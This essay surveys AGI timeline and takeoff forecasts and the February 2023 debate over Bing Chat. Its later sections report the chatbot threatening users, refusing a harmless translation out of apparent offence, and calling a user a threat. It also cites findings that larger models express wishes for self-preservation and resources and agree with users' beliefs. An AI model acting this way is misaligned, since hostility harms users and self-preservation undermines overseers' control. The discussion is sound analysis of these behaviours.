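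When pressed for detail, the sceptic made three predictions. AI would not work unsupervised where mistakes are costly, such as in ordering a factory's materials. Most applications would continue to almost work, but not quite. And AI would handle only short, self-contained tasks. It might find the best price for a particular laptop, but nobody would give it a bank account and tell it to buy a better laptop whenever it found a good deal. Kokotajlo struggled to name any important skill that AI would still lack by 2026, except perhaps controlling robots in messy surroundings.

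The prediction about short tasks has failed. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that it completes half the time. akimakimov (2026), in *AGI Progress Journal*, recorded a METR estimate of 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By November, METR was reporting up to 27 hours for public models, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. These tasks are long, but they are largely software tasks, and a 50% success rate is far too low for a factory's supply orders. Ordering a USB stick is plainly easier, though these results cannot show whether AI could do it reliably by 2024.

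The sceptic was more accurate about supervision. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, according to Fortune (2026), and people still set the research priorities. The Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and passes work judged at least as good as a professional's, partly supports each side. The best agent passed 2.5% of projects when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Most projects still fail, but AI seems to be moving quickly through the "almost working" stage.

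Kokotajlo was therefore closer on what AI would be able to do, and the sceptic was right that people would still oversee it. They also disagreed about how soon AGI would follow. The sceptic saw no reason to expect it soon after the world Kokotajlo described for 2026. Kokotajlo, who expected AGI in 2027, replied that coding and research assistants would by then be automating large parts of AI research, which would speed up further improvements. Two forecasting models published early in 2023 quantified parts of this argument.

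### Barnett's forecasting method

Barnett published the model behind his 2037 estimate on 10 February 2023 in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) gave the formal version in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. Their "Direct Approach" estimates how well a language model must predict text before it could stand in for a scientist.

It begins with a scaling law that DeepMind researchers had fitted to language models:

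*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *L* is the model's average error in predicting text, *N* is its number of parameters and *D* is the amount of text it was trained on. *E* is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. In 2021 Barnett treated *E* as human level, but under the formula a model's error reaches *E* only with infinite compute. The new method instead estimates how close to *E* the error must be to count as human level.

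The remaining error, *L* − *E*, determines how much text an ideal judge must read to tell the model's writing from a person's. Halving that error roughly doubles the length. Human judges are less perceptive, so Barnett multiplied the length by a "slowdown factor". If an expert could not tell the difference after reading a whole scientific paper (perhaps 3,000 to 10,000 words), the model should be able to do the work that goes into writing one, because the expert would notice any lack of competence. An AI might do good science without writing like a human scientist, so the result is an upper limit on the computing required. Barnett's central estimate was 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations) with 2022 algorithms.

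Barnett thought the method would most likely be useless for forecasting, though he rated existing models even lower. A commenter pointed out that the scaling law describes average internet text, so a model could get better at predicting the web in general without getting better at science.

Epoch AI turned the method into an online calculator in May 2023. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* records that the default settings at first gave a median date of 2036 for transformative AI. With the superforecasters' answers from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament as inputs, the calculator gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, though the superforecasters themselves had said about 4%. After several revisions, Epoch's *Direct Approach interactive model* showed a median of 2029, with 10% of the probability before 2025 and 10% after 2084. Epoch warned that this was not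 its considered view and switched off the interactive controls in March 2024. The median moved seven years within a year of launch, which shows how heavily it depends on the inputs.

### Davidson's model of takeoff

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a model of takeoff on 23 January, summarised in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He defined takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms could profitably automate the tasks within a year of trying. The definition therefore concerns what AI could do, even if few firms have adopted it.

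Davidson measured progress in *effective compute*, which is the money spent on a training run multiplied by the amount of computing each dollar buys and by the efficiency of the algorithms. His best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, though he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

Davidson's full report for Open Philanthropy estimates the duration in stages. In a simple calculation, effective compute grows about threefold a year, which covers a factor of 10,000 in eight years. Accounting more carefully for bottlenecks in human research lengthens this to about 12 years. Davidson then adds the effect of AI doing some of the research. If AI takes over a fifth of researchers' tasks, people can concentrate on the other four-fifths, and he estimates that work would go about 1.3 times as fast. If AI takes over two-fifths,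 it would go 1.8 times as fast. Faster research produces better AI, which automates more research, and this shortens the 12 years to about five. Running the model many times with different assumptions gives a median of about three years, partly because in some runs AI research is easier to automate than other work.

Davidson adjusted these results by judgement, and stressed that his odds were still "very much in flux". They assume that AGI arrives by 2100.

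| Takeoff lasts less than | Main estimate | If AGI needs about 10³¹ FLOP, not 10³⁶ | Counting only AI research tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | – | – |
| 1 year | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| 3 years | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 10 years | 80% | 90% | 70% |

Lower training requirements speed up takeoff in two ways. First, the gap between 20% and 100% automation cannot be larger than the distance from today's AI to AGI, so shortening that distance rules out the widest gaps. Second, if AI reaches 20% automation early, the largest training runs will still use a small share of the world's chips, and a company could cross much of the gap by buying or renting more of them. A commenter on Barnett's method tried Barnett's figures of 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ FLOP in Davidson's model and got AGI dates of 2029 and 2044.

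The model also gives less reason to expect smooth progress to bring ample warning, a link that had been central to the argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and making a language model three times larger, with three times the training data, takes about ten times the compute. If a tenfold increase in effective compute separates 20% from 100% automation, and effective compute grows between 5-fold and 100-fold a year, AI gets from one to the other in six months to a year and a half. Even without jumps in progress, Davidson put the chance of takeoff lasting less than a year at 15%.

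His best counterargument was that ability does not lie on a single scale. Machines have probably taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that are far from able to do the rest. AI might likewise automate a fifth of today's work long before it can do everything. Progress since then has been similarly uneven. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* covers both a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI and AI's continuing trouble running a business. This unevenness counts against the chimpanzee comparison, and so against the shortest takeoffs.

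Davidson had the basic model in a spreadsheet by December 2021, and his report was probably close to final before ChatGPT came out, so it was not a reaction to the chatbot. Its median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than in Cotra's 2020 report, even though both made the same assumptions about how much computing AGI needs. The difference came from larger budgets, AI's help with research, and the chance to get more out of weaker models by running them on huge amounts of hardware. Better modelling can also lead to later dates. In *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025), Kokotajlo and his colleagues report that improved modelling made their median for fully automated coding three to five years later than in their April forecast, and changed their views more than new evidence did.

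Economic effects could lag well behind AI's abilities. Davidson guessed that AI would go from being able to do 20% of economic tasks to 95% in about three years, but that its use would take around ten years to spread that far if it remained under human control. Barnett's growth-based forecast of 2047 and Davidson's forecast of 2043 for AGI are therefore closer than they look.

### OpenAI's case for starting early

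In February 2023 OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which argues that releasing successively stronger systems gives people and governments time to adapt, and that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". In a footnote, OpenAI calls short timelines with a slow takeoff the "safest quadrant". LessWrong members discussed the essay under a link post titled *Sam Altman: Planning for AGI and beyond*, which named OpenAI's chief executive as its author.

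The footnote's main argument is about a compute overhang, a stock of computing power that a new AI could suddenly exploit. If researchers stopped for ten years while chips kept improving, whoever then built AGI might be able to run it on a small cluster, and many copies could appear at once. An AGI built early would need a large share of the available hardware and would have to wait for more.

One reader objected that very short timelines leave the most room for a sudden expansion, because companies are still spending far less on computing than they could. Davidson's model supports this objection if timelines are short because AGI is easy to build, but supports OpenAI if they are short because weaker AI has been speeding up research for years. With the difficulty of AGI held fixed, a takeoff two years longer brings AGI about three years sooner. OpenAI's preferred combination of short timelines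 and a slow takeoff is therefore possible, but building AI as fast as possible does not by itself produce it.

Other readers doubted OpenAI's motives. One thought ChatGPT had intensified the race between companies, shortening timelines and making coordination harder. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander imagined ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists wanted once climate change became a real threat. Someone defended OpenAI by noting that it had delayed GPT-4 partly to avoid speeding up the race. Altman later sought money to manufacture more AI chips, and a commenter asked why someone who worried about a compute overhang would do that.

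## What Bing Chat was taken to show in February 2023

On 15 February 2023, eight days after Microsoft launched Bing Chat, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger posted *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* on LessWrong. He used "misaligned" to mean that the chatbot was behaving in ways its makers presumably did not want. The post eventually listed eleven conversations, including the *Avatar* quarrel and the reply to von Hagen. In another, Bing Chat told a user that it didn't care whether they were dead or alive. When someone asked it to translate a tweet about itself, it found the tweet online, responded as if offended and refused.

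Hubinger was surprised at how badly Microsoft and OpenAI had fine-tuned the model, because many of the faults seemed new or worse than ChatGPT's. He also raised the "scary hypothesis" that Bing Chat might run on a larger base model than ChatGPT, and that this kind of behaviour might be harder to train out of larger models. If so, developers would lose control of their systems as the systems became more capable.

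### What eleven conversations can show

A collection like this cannot show how often Bing Chat behaved badly. Users posted the conversations that startled them, Hubinger chose the most striking, and nobody outside Microsoft knew how many ordinary conversations there had been. His eleven hostile examples could have come from a thousand conversations or from ten million. Readers' own experiences varied. One had used Bing Chat for about a week, mostly for searches and friendly conversation, and had seen it turn defensive once. Another saw this within about four conversations, after an innocent question about ASCII art.

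The collection is better evidence that Bing Chat was more hostile than ChatGPT. Many more people had used ChatGPT, and some had spent weeks trying to make it misbehave. Yet commenters reported that ChatGPT became malicious only if a user asked it to play a villain or tricked it into playing one. If the two chatbots had been equally prone to threats, users should have collected more examples from ChatGPT.

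Hubinger's evidence about larger models came from a December 2022 paper he co-wrote with researchers at Anthropic. They asked language models about an assistant's wishes, and larger models more often expressed a desire for resources or self-preservation. Gwern Branwen read one of the charts as showing self-preserving answers about 60% of the time from the larger models and 50% from the smaller ones, before any RLHF. That difference is modest, and as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI #1*, a review of the week's news, expressing a wish is very different from acting on it. The paper also found that large models tended to agree with whatever the user believed, which Bing Chat generally did not do.

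John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought "misaligned" was the wrong word. He argued that language models make things up, so a threat in their output does not show that anything inside the model is planning harm. He would have counted a message as misaligned if it drove someone to hurt themselves or was optimised to do so, but most of the examples looked to him like play-acting. Hubinger replied that he had chosen them based on whether the model was doing what Microsoft and OpenAI wanted.

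Other commenters thought the difference between playing a villain and being one would matter less once models could act in the world. Researchers were already building systems in which a language model writes a plan and a robot carries it out. In such a system, a model that writes a murderous plan because it fits the story is still dangerous. Bing Chat was not connected to a robot, so Wentworth's reading fits the February conversations better than it fits these systems, and it gives little reason to think later ones would be safe.

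### The dispute over Bing Chat's training

Gwern proposed a less frightening explanation in a comment under Hubinger's post. Gwern suggested that OpenAI had given Microsoft an early GPT-4 model but not the data and methods OpenAI used for RLHF, and that Microsoft, in a hurry to beat Google, had fine-tuned the model on sample dialogues and connected it to live web search. Willison soon shared the comment with readers outside LessWrong in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT* (Sydney was Microsoft's old codename for the chatbot), and noted that it matched some of his own suspicions.

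A model trained on sample dialogues learns to continue conversations that resemble the samples. Once a user starts an argument, the conversation no longer resembles them, and the most likely continuation is more argument. Each hostile reply then becomes part of the text the model continues, so the conversation gets worse. RLHF trains a model on its own replies, including bad ones, so it can learn to become polite again after going wrong.

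Live search may also explain the reply to von Hagen. The tweets that Bing Chat found could have introduced the conflict into the conversation before he said anything provocative.

Gwern's evidence included Microsoft's description of the model as more powerful than ChatGPT and the refusal of its chief executive, Satya Nadella, to say whether it was GPT-4. Bing Chat also often repeated itself, which base models tend to do and human raters dislike. It also seemed nearly impossible to set up RLHF in the ten weeks between the launches of ChatGPT and Bing Chat, although Nadella had first seen the new model the previous summer.

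Microsoft's own account of the training also suggested that Bing Chat had been trained without RLHF. At the launch, Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's engineering work on responsible AI, said the company had fine-tuned the model with OpenAI. She also said the model had played a hostile user in thousands of simulated test conversations, and that Microsoft had then used it to label the results. She did not mention reinforcement learning, but this is weak evidence because many researchers count RLHF as a kind of fine-tuning, as one commenter pointed out.

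Mikhail Parakhin, a senior figure on the Bing team, said on Twitter that the model behind Bing Chat was the best OpenAI had produced so far, which suggested GPT-4. But he also said that it could not look at images, which GPT-4 was rumoured to be able to do, and an anonymous source told Gwern that it was not GPT-4. For a while Gwern thought it might be a GPT-3 model with much more training.

A more basic objection to blaming the lack of RLHF was that two earlier models, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, had also gone without it and did not repeat themselves as Bing Chat did. Leaving out RLHF was not enough to cause the repetition, so Microsoft's substitute must also have been poor. 80,000 Hours' *What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk* suggested that Microsoft might instead have used RLHF badly, with too little data, poor data or a worse algorithm.

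Parakhin said that Sydney had run for a year in several countries, mostly India and Indonesia, without any complaints of this kind. That seems to be wrong, because Fortune (2023) found a post on Microsoft's support forum, dated 23 November 2022, in which a user in India reported that Sydney had said "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not verify the conversation, but it resembles the later ones. The post predates ChatGPT's release by a week, so the rush after ChatGPT cannot have created the hostile character, though it may explain why Microsoft released the chatbot anyway. Microsoft told reporters that the Indian trials had begun in late 2020 with earlier models. If the November version still ran on one of those, the hostility did not come from OpenAI's larger model, which would count against Hubinger's hypothesis.

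In March 2023, Microsoft settled part of the dispute by confirming that Bing Chat ran on an early version of GPT-4. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing out a version that needed more training. IBTimes UK also covered the warning in *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*. Gwern took this as confirmation that Microsoft had skipped RLHF. The *Journal*'s report strongly supports his claim, but it did not specify which training was missing.

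If Gwern was right, Bing Chat showed what happens when a company in a hurry skips RLHF, not that RLHF had failed on a larger model. One commenter called this the good news. Gwern was less optimistic, because people had been getting around ChatGPT's RLHF since its release.

The same explanation makes Bing Chat more relevant to timelines. An unfinished GPT-4 was already outperforming ChatGPT on some tasks, so the finished version would probably be better. Gwern called Bing Chat a loose lower bound on GPT-4's capabilities. Its good answers were therefore better evidence of how fast AI was advancing than its threats were.

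### The fire alarm debate

The idea of a fire alarm for AI comes from Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The essay opens with a 1968 experiment in which groups of three students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups neither reacted to the smoke nor reported it. In follow-up experiments, students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. People can see smoke without an alarm, but the alarm lets them leave without looking foolish. Yudkowsky expected no equivalent signal for AGI.

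*Bing chat is the AI fire alarm* argued that the time for alarm had come. Its author, claiming to have no status to lose, offered to panic first in the hope of making panic respectable. The post gave two reasons. Bing Chat seemed far more intelligent than ChatGPT, for example in working out from a short story about a married couple whether the husband loved dogs. It also had a childish, emotional character, which the author thought would make an excellent front for a manipulator. In the comments, the author added that Bing Chat had shown more initiative than they expected from a language model when it looked up a tweet and refused to translate it, and that extending the trend by even a year would put AI on the verge of superintelligence.

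A self-described layman replied with the largest revision in the discussion. This commenter had vaguely expected advanced AI around 2050, a date based on "utter whimsy", but expected it within the decade after using ChatGPT and within five years after Bing Chat. Like Barnett, the commenter was partly learning what language models could already do. But the original date had so little basis that the size of the revision mainly shows how weakly the commenter had held it.

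The post's main critic found Bing Chat unsurprising, arguing that it performed about as well as one should expect from GPT-4 and that people could already get GPT-3 to play equally unpleasant characters. The critic added that Bing Chat seemed to search the web for most messages, so it had not necessarily decided to look up the tweet. The post's author replied that the conversation logs included messages it had answered without searching. The critic gave AGI a 10% chance within two to three years, 50% within 10 to 15 years and 90% by 2050. The critic also argued that someone whose timeline already included a strange and frightening GPT-4 should not update again when it arrived.

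Another commenter disagreed, arguing that Bing Chat could have fallen short of the trend of larger models improving at a predictable rate. Its success should therefore shorten the timeline of anyone who hadn't been certain it would keep up, at least a little. The critic conceded this but called the evidence "borderline trivial".

The disagreement was therefore about how much to update, and that depends on how likely the same result would have been if timelines were long. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that you give short timelines a 30% chance. You think a model like Bing Chat has a 95% chance of keeping to the trend if timelines are short and an 80% chance if they are long. When it does keep to the trend, your new probability is

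0.30 × 0.95 / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.285 / 0.845 ≈ 34%.

If you had thought the result only 50% likely under long timelines, you should move further.

| Chance of keeping to the trend if timelines are long | Short timelines, if the model keeps to the trend | Short timelines, if it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 34% | 10% |
| 50% | 45% | 4% |

The last column is a useful check, because anyone who shortened their timeline a great deal after Bing Chat should have been ready to lengthen it a great deal if the model had disappointed. The critic's position corresponds to the first row, where an expected success justifies a small update and a failure would have justified a large one. That seems about right for people who had followed language models closely, though the critic agreed that newcomers could reasonably update more.

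Bing Chat's threats were almost no evidence about when AGI would arrive, because a badly trained chatbot is about as likely to threaten people if AGI is 30 years away as if it is five years away. The threats could still have changed the date by changing what people did. One forum member, considering the past year's events, including Bing Chat, wrote that commercial success would attract investment and speed up AI development, while secrecy between companies and frightened legislators might slow it down. By April 2023 the press was reporting that Google had begun to publish less of its research.

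The fire alarm post's extrapolation was wrong, since superintelligence had not arrived a year later. A commenter in the same discussion gave a more modest warning that anyone could turn a chatbot into an agent by asking it what an agent would do next, carrying out the step and reporting back the result. The warning came true within weeks, and the commenter later added a note pointing to Auto-GPT, which ran such a loop automatically.

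### Was it a warning shot?

Some members judged Bing Chat as a fire alarm, an event that can prompt people to act even if it provides little evidence. One thought that the alarm had been ringing for years and that many people had finally heard it. The critic doubted that Bing Chat would help, because outsiders could not easily see from a rude search engine why AI might threaten humanity's survival, and might draw the wrong lesson.

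Gwern later made a more general argument about "warning shots", accidents that do little harm but are alarming enough to make people take a danger seriously. Gwern argued that calling something a warning shot is a conclusion, not an observation. Because by definition nothing terrible happened, anyone who was not already worried can call it a minor bug that the company has fixed. A promise to take AI risk seriously after a warning shot is therefore circular, since people will only count an accident as a warning shot if it convinces them.

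Others answered with historical cases, such as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which killed nobody but turned many people against nuclear power. Gwern replied that worse nuclear accidents had provoked little reaction, so people can identify warning shots only afterwards. This is a good reason not to rely on a warning shot, but people can avoid the circularity by naming in advance the event and what they will do about it.

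Yudkowsky thought some people had already done this and been wrong. In a tweet that the fire alarm post quotes, he mocked effective altruists who had assured him that sensible companies would keep an AI off the internet once it began to treat people as threats. Bing Chat had written that von Hagen was a threat, and Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. The assurance, as Yudkowsky paraphrased it, was wrong, although Bing Chat was far too weak to test how a company would treat a really dangerous system.

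### Conjecture's claim that AGI was in sight

On 18 February the AI safety company Conjecture published the month's boldest forecast in *AGI in sight* (2023), which gave AGI a "significant probability" of arriving in less than five years. The company could think of no obstacle that would last more than six months once people put effort into removing it. It cited progress in game-playing agents, image and speech models and robots, and claimed that AI was superhuman at almost any task for which people could define a benchmark. Microsoft released Bing Chat while Conjecture was still writing, so the forecast was not based on it.

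Readers denied the claim about benchmarks most directly, and others pointed out that robots still lacked human-level control of movement. Several readers complained that Conjecture had not defined AGI. ChatGPT already met a broad definition, under which the five-year forecast meant very little.

The most telling objection came from a commenter who expected AGI sooner than most of the forum, with a median of eight to nine years, but still called the claim about obstacles "absurdly far off the mark". Another reader suggested that ten authors sampled from the main machine-learning conferences would name more than ten distinct obstacles. Someone can expect AGI soon and still believe that difficult problems remain, if they think researchers will probably solve them in time.

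Conjecture had asked readers who knew of major obstacles to say so without describing them, presumably to avoid helping developers. Supporters argued that there was no good reason to speak, because a wrong idea would add nothing and a correct one would bring AGI closer. Mowshowitz kept quiet for the same reason that week about his ideas for making chatbots invent fewer facts.

Opponents replied that developers would run into the obstacles anyway, and that nobody could check a claim whose counterevidence had to stay secret. One reader suggested a compromise in which people would share only how much time their obstacles would add, which would at least have produced numbers to compare. That reader's own estimate was about three years. As it was, the post's central claim was very hard to challenge, even though the post asked readers to question everyone's views on AGI.

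Conjecture's five-year forecast runs until February 2028, but "significant probability" will be too vague to score even then. Its claim about six months looks too strong. After almost four years of enormous investment, the best AI agent still fails most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so either some obstacle has lasted much longer than six months or there were many more obstacles than Conjecture saw.

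### Haste, takeoff and the return of Sydney

More cautious writers drew conclusions about companies instead of dates. In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, asked whether these were the first signs of the dangers he had written about, and answered "yes and no". He thought that Bing Chat was probably acting out a kind of story it had seen before and had not developed goals of its own. He leaned towards Gwern's explanation and expected the behaviour to be easy to change. But he was disturbed that nobody could say why it was happening. Companies were building ever more powerful systems without knowing what they had made, and an easy fix might give false reassurance.

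80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, also saw evidence that companies were racing and would release products too early. But it compared Bing Chat to a video game released full of bugs, and guessed that companies would take more care as their systems became more dangerous. Karnofsky feared that market pressure could lead companies to release much more powerful systems too early as well. Bing Chat's release could not show which view was right, because Microsoft risked at most embarrassment.

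Mowshowitz put most of his probability on Gwern's explanation. He thought ChatGPT and Bing Chat had drawn huge resources into AI and started a race, which would probably make AGI come sooner and go worse. But they had also frightened people while AI was still mostly harmless, which he thought made this a good time for a fire alarm. He worried that companies would respond with superficial precautions that hid the next warning.

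He was one of the few to connect the episode with takeoff. He thought AGI was less likely to come soon than most people he knew who took the danger seriously did, but he had always expected any takeoff to be hard, with AI passing beyond human control within days. He now asked whether the new chatbots might instead be the start of a slow takeoff, and found it hard to say. Some people felt much more productive, but most of what his family consumed was food, energy, housing and care. He thought it plausible but not obvious that AI would raise productivity in those areas, because there were barriers to new ways of working. In Christiano's view, a gradual takeoff should show up in the economy, where there was little sign of one in February 2023.

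Gwern had also predicted that the Sydney character would last longer than the product. Bing Chat could search the web, so articles about its outbursts could shape its next replies, and within days it was retrieving the forum's comments about it. Later models would be trained on the same articles. About a year and a half later, Gwern noted reports of manipulative or threatening characters resembling Sydney in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and in Microsoft Copilot. These are selected examples too, and Copilot directly succeeded Bing Chat, so its manner may come from Microsoft's own training. Text from the web is a more plausible source for Claude 3 Opus, because a different company built it. However, a model trained on enough fiction about hostile machines might have produced such a character without any text about Sydney.
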